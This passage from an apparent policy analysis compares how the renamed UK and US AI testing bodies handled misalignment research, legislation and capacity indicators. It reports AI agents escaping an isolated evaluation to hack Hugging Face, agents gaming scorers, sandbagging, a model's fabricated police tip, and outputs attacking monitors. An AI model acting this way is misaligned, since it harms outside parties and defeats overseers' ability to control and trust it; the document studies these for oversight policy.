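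The renaming did not cause this growth, but it also did not stop work that was already under way. The institute published its self-replication benchmark and a paper on control measures within about ten weeks of the change, so staff must have started both earlier. It had also announced in August 2024 that it would study safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), with a focus on loss of control. The figures understate misuse research, because the institute keeps most of its work on biology and chemistry private.

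The institute's methods are another reason to doubt that "security" changed how its staff think. In its May 2025 research agenda, AISI said that its Autonomous Systems team borrows from nuclear engineering and aviation, two of the fields that the Center for AI Policy had named as examples of safety rather than security. One borrowed method is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backward through the failures that could combine to cause it. To copy itself, for example, a model must reach its own weights, find a computer to run them on and avoid notice, so preventing any one of these prevents the accident. The other method, system-theoretic process analysis, examines who is supposed to control what and how an instruction or a warning could be wrong, late or missing. Neither method needs an adversary. The team also planned to test whether a model could, without human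 reviewers noticing, plant weaknesses in its developer's code that made the weights easier to steal.

### An American record that started narrow

The American institute's main guidance was already about misuse when the institute still had "safety" in its name. The second draft of NIST's AI 800-1, from January 2025, has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The first draft covered misuse too, and the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 dealt mostly with hacking, biology and software. An early 2025 post on agent hijacking concerned attacks on AI systems. The old institute employed Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and may have studied misalignment without publishing the results. But judging by the public record, there was little misalignment testing for the renaming to cut.

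The security framing did change the kind of misuse work the public sees. Five of the six misuse items since June 2025 are evaluations of Chinese models, and the sixth is the draft guidance on uplift studies. In that time, the center itself has not published a test of an American model for dangerous abilities, except as a comparison. The shift from testing American models before release to measuring foreign competitors is therefore more obvious than any shift from misalignment to misuse.

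A March 2026 presentation gives similar evidence. In it, NIST (2026) listed the center's five focus areas as spreading the use of AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list includes neither misalignment nor misuse by name, although "secure deployment" could cover some of both.

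On its current page, NIST tells the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, such as a hidden backdoor. It lists no matching task for American systems, even though the agents that broke into other organizations in the summer of 2026 were American. The center could still study American systems under its general duty to test for "demonstrable risks", because those break-ins showed that agents can hack without instructions.

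The American counts are minimums because the center reportedly stopped publishing reports and does classified testing. It may have run sabotage tests like the British ones. The two items in the misalignment column show what the center chose, or was allowed, to tell the public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation in July 2026 in which its agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

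METR examined the agents' behavior and published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

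This motive is familiar from the US center's December 2025 research, which treated agents' gaming of their scoring software as a measurement problem. At Hugging Face, an interest in the scorer seems to have led agents to attack a real company. The center's researchers could hardly have predicted that from an agent that disabled a check in a program, but the two cases show why it is risky to put off the question of motive.

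In Britain, the chair of the Commons science committee responded by asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the United States, Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation.

The White House's position was mixed. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that in the September accord, the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". Both commitments concern misalignment, though they don't use the word. But President Trump dismissed the concerns that followed the incidents, blaming "negative forces", and gave his new Super Intelligence Force the job of keeping the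 country in the lead.

The most detailed response was the guidance on control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October. Its definition excludes anything an agent does at the direction of "any adversarial source" (quoted in National Law Review). NSA and CISA, both security agencies, therefore helped define a kind of incident by the absence of an adversary, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that security requires one.

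The incident also shows why that claim was too simple. After the break-in, Hugging Face's staff had to find and close the security hole whether the intruder was a criminal or a misbehaving AI agent. Unprompted behavior became a security matter once agents could hack well enough to harm outsiders.

The break-in was only part of the reason for the guidance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that NIST presented the guidance as a step toward carrying out the 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan covered AI systems that fail as well as those under attack. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, Raunak and Cihon quoted its call to limit damage to critical services "if systems fail". According to MeriTalk, NIST is also considering two parts for its updated general guide to incident response, one for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse,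 malfunction and other unintended actions.

### Incidents and slower dangers

A defender of the narrowing argument could still object that a security body may respond well to a break-in but neglect problems that have not caused one. A deceptive model might behave perfectly during testing, and a company that lets AI systems do most of its research might lose track of what they are doing over many months, with no single event to report.

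Even ordinary incidents can stay hidden for a long time. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October 2026. His own tally is more than 80. Mitiga sells security services, so he has reason to count generously, but the delays he describes come from the companies' disclosures. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. A model that gives slightly worse answers on safety research could go unnoticed for longer.

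An organization can also contain an agent without understanding why it tried to leave its permitted area. Security specialists are good at containment, and most of the October guidance is about it. The three agencies tell developers to limit agents' network access, place decoys that reveal when an agent is outside its permitted area, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their setup.

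Two of the practices go further. The agencies warn that a monitored model's output may contain an attack on the monitor itself, which is a warning about deception. They also call for "training-safe recovery" when an incident happens during training. If a developer punishes a model each time its monitor catches it cheating and then resumes training, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat where the monitor does not look, and the developer could not easily tell which. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the bad behavior nor make it harder to detect. This is a central concern of alignment research, but the guidance is voluntary, and the center has published no experiments on the subject.

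The objection is weaker against the UK institute, because 13 of its 18 posts on unprompted behavior and control came out before the Hugging Face break-in. In December 2025, AISI published a study of ten ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In May 2026, it released a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee as they improve, and how today's oversight could deteriorate. By July, its control team was attacking the monitors that AI companies use on their own models. In a November letter, the directors warned the prime minister about automated AI research before it had caused any known accident.

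### Britain and the United States

The prediction that the security framing would narrow testing from misalignment to misuse was wrong for Britain. The government's examples suggested a narrower remit, and the institute dropped bias as a subject. But it was free to treat a model that might escape or sabotage research as a serious risk with security implications, and it had the money and the staff who wanted to study such models. The security label may have helped, since ministers who want to stop cyberattacks can easily see why an agent that carries them out unprompted is a problem. Research on a model's honesty would be harder to justify under that label if the institute lost the people who now connect honesty to security.

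For the United States, the evidence supports a more modest criticism. The center's task list leaves out misalignment, its stated focus areas are mostly about competition and adoption, and its clearest work on uncontrolled agents came three months after American AI agents had broken into a company. But the old institute had published no more on the subject than the center has, so there is little sign that the change of name ended such work. The government has not disclosed whether the center privately tests American models for deception, which would settle the matter.

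## Did the testing survive because both parties wanted it?

Support from both parties helped the testing survive, but it was probably not the main cause. Republicans and Democrats in Congress have voted together for the US center since 2024, but they have not passed a law establishing it or raised its yearly appropriation. The Trump administration was not obliged to keep the center open, and its own reasons for doing so, mainly competition with China and national security, explain the choice better than bipartisan support does. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the institute, and a Labour government later renamed it and gave it more money.

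### The bills and the votes

Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that year by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. The same four senators reintroduced it for the renamed center on 26 February 2026. Young's office said the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the center's "pro-innovation rebranding".

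The bill would authorize the center to develop voluntary standards and tests, and it includes provisions that appeal to each party. According to MeriTalk, NIST would develop standards for detecting AI-made content and safeguards against chemical, biological and hacking threats. Congress's auditors would look for federal regulations that hold back AI.

In the House, the main sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In January 2026 he argued that the institute and the center had "many of the same functions" and that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start its own agency (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). He introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June with one Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three other Republicans. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

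That vote is less impressive than it looks. The House Science Committee passed ten bills on AI and data centers at the same session, eight of them unanimously. H.R. 9363 also creates no regulatory power and leaves testing voluntary.

The amendments are better evidence of what both parties want. The text before the committee dealt mostly with misuse and with attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaks and tampering. Democrats proposed adding research on interpretability, standards for agents, and a duty to assess trends in AI research done autonomously by AI systems. The committee accepted all three by voice vote, so its Republicans were willing to have the center study a danger close to loss of control. The UK institute's directors raised the same subject, autonomous AI research, with their prime minister five months later.

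### What the House bill would protect

No law establishes the center. A commerce secretary set it up, and a later one could close it. Transformer argues that a law would protect the center from political influence and help it attract staff. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text the committee took up, shows how much protection the bill would provide.

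- **Influence.** The director would take part in any process on AI policy that the president's staff convenes among the agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Chris Fall, the director in June 2026, was reportedly not in the first discussions of Anthropic's Mythos.
- **Leadership.** The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months. But the director would have no fixed term, so an administration could remove another one as quickly as it removed Collin Burns.
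- **Publication.** The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". The committee voted 16 days after news broke that the White House had halted the center's reports, and it did not require the center to publish anything.
- **Duration.** The law would expire after five years. If Congress passed it in December 2026, it would last until December 2031 and so carry the center through the change of president in January 2029.

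The bill would therefore make it harder to abolish the center but not much harder to silence it.

### Why agreement has not produced more money

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law. The $20 million is twice the center's yearly appropriation but only a third more than it had in 2026 with its loan.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, slightly more than the UK institute's annual budget. He then withdrew it, explaining that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favored more than $20 million but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". FedScoop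 reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have voted for the $100 million.

Transformer gives a more concrete reason for the retreat. A House rule bars new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. This fits Babin's worry about the bill's progress, and it makes the low figure poor evidence of hostility to the center, since the leaders of both parties on Babin's committee wanted more. The members also put off two related problems. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift a cap of 15 on the specialists the center could hire outside the usual federal pay rules, and Lofgren withdrew one on the repayment of loans, apparently including the center's own.

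Supporters of the 2024 bill had hoped to attach it to the annual defense policy law, but they failed after a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Cruz has since become chairman of the committee that must approve the new version, and the committee does not seem to have voted on it.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has supported both a law and more resources. But the administration also removed a director after four days and stopped the center's public reports. An administration can want a testing office to exist and also want to control it, so these actions are consistent, but they show that a senior official's support guarantees little.

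### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position at the start of December 2026 |
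|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | Authorize the center's work on standards and tests | In Senate committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Obernolte (R), Foushee (D) | Establish the center in law at $20 million a year | Through House committee, no floor vote |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu (D), Obernolte (R) | Combine more than 20 proposals, one on the center | Introduced in April |
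| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports from frontier developers | Trahan rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Require NSA review before release | Introduced in November |

House Republicans hoped to pass a larger package before the handover, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November. The package would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Obernolte had suggested in September that a combined bill could reach the floor in December. But he also called the process "frustratingly slow", and none of the AI bills his committee had cleared had yet reached a vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

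The main dispute is over state laws and hardly concerns the center. The draft package, which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Most Democrats considered this too broad. On 19 November Trahan's office published an outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

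The center's supporters have to choose between a bill about the center alone, which would probably pass more easily, and the package the parties are fighting over, which includes the $100 million.

In some ways the center's prospects should improve in January. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the Senate bill, is next in line. Ted Lieu of California, who wrote the American Leadership in AI Act with Obernolte, will join the House Democratic leadership. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying AI models, a larger role than the center has now. But President Trump can still veto a bill. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law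 uncertain.

Democrats may also ask for more than the White House will accept. Trump's June order on testing expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of models. If the new majority ties the center's legal status to compulsory tests, it could make one of the few uncontested parts of AI policy partisan.

### Would both parties' support alone have been enough?

Agreement between the parties did not by itself decide what the center kept. The center's official tasks stopped including the authentication of AI-made content in June 2025. A year later, the House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 for a bill that directs NIST to support research and standards on this subject, and the cross-party Senate bill includes it too. Members may have cared less about it in 2025, but nothing suggests that it ever divided them.

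Opposition from one party seems to have mattered more than support from both. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal Biden's order on AI for imposing "radical left-wing ideas" and called for AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". The phrase "human flourishing" reappeared in the research agreement from which NIST cut AI fairness in March 2025. The platform attacked the order, not the institute or its tests of dangerous abilities, so those tests were easier for a Republican administration to keep.

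### Other reasons to keep a testing office

Companies wanted one place in government to deal with. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements from Senator Todd Young's office, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, urged Congress to "empower" the center. If the companies' wishes shaped the center, we would expect protections for companies that neither rivalry with China nor fear of AI would call for. H.R. 9363 would provide one by exempting what companies share with the center from public disclosure and barring federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate them.

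But companies have not gotten the single contact they wanted. By autumn 2026 they also had to deal with the NSA, the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office. The companies' wishes better explain why testing stayed voluntary than why the center stayed open.

If the testing survived because of competition with China, the center should have kept publishing on Chinese models even when it published nothing on American ones. It did so in July 2026, when it released assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the reported halt. No other explanation predicts that exception as well. The rivalry also gave Commerce Secretary Lutnick a reason to praise the center in public. It does not explain the agreements to test American models before release, since comparing them with Chinese models requires only models that are already publicly available.

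The security agencies had reasons to want those tests. If their interest was the main cause, testing should have survived and moved toward the agencies with secret clearances. The June order moved hacking tests in that direction by letting the NSA's director decide which models count as dangerous. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would go further. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but developers would have to submit models to the NSA for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

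That proposal also has sponsors from both parties, and it could leave the center with little to do. Members of Congress can agree that the government should test frontier models without agreeing that this office should do it. The security explanation therefore accounts for the survival of testing much better than the survival of the center, although in 2025 the center already had the agreements and staff to run the tests.

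The other explanations also depend on the staff who stayed, because political support could not have produced an evaluation of DeepSeek in ten weeks without people who knew how to run one. If the work depended entirely on these staff, it should stop when they leave, whichever party is in power. It did not stop when the center lost a director, and the Kimi K3 assessment appeared three days after Fall resigned. Losing senior technical staff may matter more. Paul Christiano withdrew from all model evaluations in September 2026, and the center has published no new assessment of a model since July. But the White House was also tightening its control over the center in those months, which is another possible cause.

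Alarm over the models of 2026 came too late to explain why the center survived 2025. The Senate bill also came before the alarm, as did Obernolte's plan for a law, which he announced in January, three months before the tests of Claude Mythos Preview. But the alarm seems to have changed what officials wanted from the center. In January, Kratsios told the House committee that the center should focus on "legacy work around standards". In July, a day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, he spoke to the same committee about the cost of recruiting people to test models. On 23 July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill to require a shutdown capability for the most powerful systems.

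Fear also made the center's position less stable. The June order that gave the NSA its role was a response to models that could hack. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had reportedly helped to manage the center and halt its reports, lost his job in November after a series of cyber threats and outages. President Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the post, according to a source in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross's successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer. No law settles whether she will let the center publish again, so the decision is up to the White House.

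### Britain as a comparison

Two of the American motives are weaker in Britain. Its leading developer, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company, so Britain has less of an industry of its own to ask for a single contact in government, and less of a lead over China to defend. Its institute still grew much faster than the American center. Labour kept the Conservatives' institute after taking office in 2024, and gave it more money both before and after the alarm of 2026. A testing body can therefore do well even where these two motives are weaker.

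The British case supports the idea that backing from both parties matters, because the new Labour government could have closed the institute but funded it instead. However, this is only one change of government. Labour also dropped the work on bias although no hostile party had taken over, so partisan opposition cannot be the only reason such work ends.

A British government with a majority can fund an institute inside one of its own departments without the other party's help. The American center's supporters need a committee, both chambers and the president to approve a law, and then they need another law to fund the center. A few senators could stop the 2024 bill even though its sponsors came from both parties.

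## How can one tell whether the capacity survived?

Capacity means the people, money, access, methods and authority that let a body test AI models and get others to listen to its findings. No single number measures all of that. On the seven indicators below, the UK institute scored higher than the US center in 2026, and the order reverses only if early access to models is weighted far above everything else. It is harder to tell whether either body has gained or lost capacity, because the answer depends on the baseline and on how the indicators are weighted.

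### Published proposals

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask four questions about anyone who tests AI systems:

- Who decides what to test, and who controls the money, computers and model access?
- On what terms does the evaluator get these resources?
- Is the evaluation good enough for its purpose?
- Can the evaluator choose its targets, publish its results and continue its work without anyone else's approval?

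The questions draw partly on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they control their methods and the presentation of their results.

Adan and colleagues show why counting joint projects isn't enough. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but no public record shows that it ran any of the models. A simple count would credit all three countries equally. They also warn that "not documented" means unreported, not absent, which applies to any scoring based on public records.

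*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers using yes-or-no conditions. In safety research, for example, the second-highest tier requires national research bodies and published work, plus either funding or methods. Two people who check the same conditions should arrive at the same tier, but a weak study counts as much as a good one.

Two other proposals concern private auditors. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that developers now largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse that would assign accredited auditors to developers, with money from an industry fee, so that no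 company could pick its own auditor. Who pays and who controls access matter just as much for government testers.

### Seven indicators

The indicators below take their yes-or-no form from the tier scheme and their questions about access, money and publication from the other proposals. A scorer uses only public information to give one body 0, 1 or 2 points for one calendar year. A question mark means the public record is not enough to determine the score.

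- **Early testing.** Two points if the body or a developer reported that year that the body had tested an unreleased model or its safeguards, and no cooperating developer publicly left it out of a frontier launch. One point if there were such tests but a developer left it out at least once. Zero if nobody reported a test. The scorer also notes how many days the body had the model before launch.
- **Expert staff.** Two points for at least 100 technical employees at the end of the year, one for 25 to 99, zero for fewer. Borrowed experts do not count.
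- **Secure money.** Two points if the government has committed money for more than a year ahead, one if for a year or less, zero if it has committed none. Loans and gifts do not count.
- **Legal standing.** One point if a law establishes the body, and one if a law entitles it to test models before release.
- **Work on loss of control.** Two points if the body published its own results on what models did without instructions, one if it published only guidance, methods or plans on the subject, zero if it published nothing.
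- **Public findings.** Two points if the body published test results for a named model that the developer had shared with it, one if only for models that anyone could get, zero if for none.
- **Decisions changed.** Two points if a government cited one of the body's findings when it announced a decision, one if only a developer said that a finding had led it to change a product, zero otherwise.

Two people should score separately and compare their results before discussing them, since discussion can hide how unclear a rule was. Adan and colleagues reached their judgments by consensus among three researchers, so readers cannot tell how often the three would have agreed on their own.

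### What the indicators miss, and how to game them

The number of agreements would be a poor substitute for the early testing indicator. The US center had agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026, but that number doesn't show which version of a model the center gets, how long it has access, or what it may publish. Some agreements are not mainly about testing. The AI Security Institute, for example, describes its latest memorandum with Google DeepMind as an expansion of their research collaboration.

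Counting tests is also an incomplete measure, because nobody knows how many models the testers asked for and did not get. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to share a model. A developer could also satisfy the indicator by handing over a model the day before launch, so the number of days before launch matters. The UK institute's shortest round of tests can take two weeks, which suggests a minimum of 14 days.

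Staff numbers are a poor measure of what people are able or allowed to do. Paul Christiano would have counted as an expert at the US center in September 2026, although he had withdrawn from all model evaluations. CNA reported that the White House planned to move three senior officials out of the center. If it does, they could drop out of the count while doing much the same work, or stay in it while working for someone else. A body can also raise its number by calling policy advisers technical. In mid-2026, AISI described its team as having "100+ technical staff" without defining "technical".

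Governments can make funding look larger by announcing several programs together. 10 Downing Street said the October 2026 budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, lists £120 million of new money for the UK institute. The rest of the £500 million does not pay for the institute's tests.

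A law can create an office or a title without giving it any power. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law, passed in September 2026, under which outside evaluators can earn an official designation, but developers don't have to use them. A legal basis also does not guarantee independence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral oversight by independent federal agencies, so the US center could be established by law and still answer closely to the White House.

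The indicator for loss of control counts publications, so it misses private research. It can also give points for an accident. The UK institute's report on the agents that attacked real people in July 2026 counts as a result on unprompted behavior, though nobody at the institute meant to run that experiment. The US center earns two points for its 2025 study of agents that cheat in tests, although the center treated cheating as a measurement problem. A body could also raise its score by relabeling ordinary work as loss-of-control research.

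A body can improve its score for public findings by publishing only the results that suit its government or its partners. A body may also score low because it has a good reason not to publish, such as the risk that a report on biological weapons would help someone make them. Readers should also check which version of a model the results describe. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a finding apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, so a newer version would need a new review.

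Of the seven indicators, changed decisions are the closest to what people want from a testing body, and the hardest to verify. A prime minister can cite a finding to support a decision he had already made, and a company can thank its testers for a trivial fix. The indicator also misses influence that stays secret and cases where the testers found nothing that needed changing.

### The scores

The 2026 columns run to early December. A short note beside each score gives the main evidence for it.

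| Indicator | US 2024 | US 2025 | US 2026 | UK 2024 | UK 2025 | UK 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early testing | 2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1) | 2 (Anthropic's filters) | 2 (models not named) | 2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1) | 2 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 1 (missed Mythos 5.1) |
| Days of access, not scored | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? (four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Expert staff | ? | ? | ? | ? (dozens of staff in all) | ? | 2 (100+) |
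| Secure money | 1 ($10m a year) | 1 ($10m a year) | 1 ($10m a year; loan excluded) | 1 or 2 | 2 (£240m) | 2 (£120m more) |
| Legal standing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work on loss of control | 0 | 2 (cheating study) | 1 (incident guidance) | 1 (one post) | 2 (sabotage tests) | 2 (attacks by agents) |
| Public findings | 2 (o1) | 1 (DeepSeek) | 1 (Chinese models) | 2 (o1) | 2 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2 (GPT-6 Astra) |
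| Decisions changed | 0 | 1 (Anthropic's filters) | 0 | 0 | 1 (Anthropic's filters) | 2 (Cabinet committee) |
| **Total without staff, out of 12** | **5** | **7** | **5** | **6 or 7** | **9** | **9** |

The totals leave out staff because there is no published count for the US center. This probably makes the center look better than it should, since it had less than a third of the UK institute's staff in July 2026.

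The least certain American scores are the two points for early testing in 2025 and 2026. The first depends on Anthropic's account that it gave testers early versions of its filters, and the second on NIST's statement that some of the center's 40-odd evaluations covered unreleased models. The two points for Britain's Cabinet committee are also generous, because a cyberattack had alarmed the prime minister the week before.

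### How the weights change the answer

In 2026, the US center scores higher than the UK institute on only one indicator, early testing. If early testing counts *w* times as much as each of the other indicators, the US center's total is 2*w* + 3 and the UK institute's is *w* + 8, so the center has the higher total only if *w* is greater than 5.

Some people, such as officials mainly concerned with protecting government networks, might accept a weight that high because they care mostly about seeing new models first. But part of the center's lead comes from secrecy. The UK institute is known to have missed Mythos 5.1, whereas the center does not name the unreleased models it tests, so outsiders would hardly notice if it missed one. If the rule required the name of a tested model, the center would score zero for early testing in 2026 and would not lead on anything.

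The direction of change is much more sensitive to the weights. With equal weights, the US center has the same total in 2026 as in 2024. Its total rises from 5 to 6 if work on loss of control counts double, but falls from 7 to 6 if public findings count double. Both weightings are reasonable, so people who agree on every fact about the center can still disagree about whether it has declined.

The direction of the UK institute's change between 2025 and 2026 also depends on the weights. Its total stays at 9 with equal weights, falls from 11 to 10 if early testing counts double, and rises from 10 to 11 if changed decisions count double. Each of these changes is a single point, and a stricter reading of one rule could cancel any of them. The UK institute's four-point lead over the center in 2026 is harder to attribute to such scoring choices.

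For most purposes, the rows are more useful than the total, because two bodies with the same total can have different needs. A body that has money but no access needs an agreement with developers or a law, while one that has access but no money needs a larger budget.

### Compared with what?

The table compares each body with itself in 2024, which is the easiest baseline to use and suits a reader who wants to know how the renamings and the years around them affected the two bodies. Against this baseline, the UK institute grew. The US center kept its testing and its $10 million, though that money bought less, and it published less about American models.

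A minister deciding how much to spend should ask whether capacity kept up with the models. In February 2026, the UK institute estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean it grows about 34-fold in two years (2^(24/4.7)). The institute's older estimate of eight months gives eightfold growth. The US center's yearly appropriation did not grow. The UK institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, which might match the slower rate but almost certainly not the faster one.

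A finished test mostly runs by itself, so testing a model that can do tasks 34 times as long does not take 34 times as many people. A better check is whether a body still has tests that the best models fail. In hacking, two models had beaten even the UK institute's hardest range by December 2026. By this measure, even the better-funded body had fallen behind the models in at least one field. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that if models can hide their abilities from evaluators, even a law requiring tests would not be enough. A body could therefore score well on all seven indicators and still miss an ability that matters.

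The need for testing may also have grown faster than the models' abilities. According to The Straits Times, Prime Minister Burnham said Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

Judging the effect of the renaming itself means guessing what would have happened without it. In Britain, the most natural comparison is the same government keeping the institute's old name. The institute would probably have done much the same work, because its main shifts in research began before the renaming, though it would have been freer to return to work on bias.

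The American comparison is harder because one can imagine two alternatives. If the Trump administration had kept the old name, the center might have looked much as it does now, or the White House might have closed an office it associated with President Biden, in which case the renaming saved the testing. If Trump had lost the 2024 election, the institute would probably have had a different mandate, but that comparison measures the effect of the election rather than the renaming.

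Australia and Canada both have institutes that kept "safety" in their names, and both took part in the joint tests that Adan and colleagues examined. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises, but no record shows that Canada ran a model in any of them. Keeping the word evidently does not guarantee that an institute runs its own tests. This evidence is limited, though. Neither country has a leading AI developer, so their experience cannot show what an American institute would have done under its old name.
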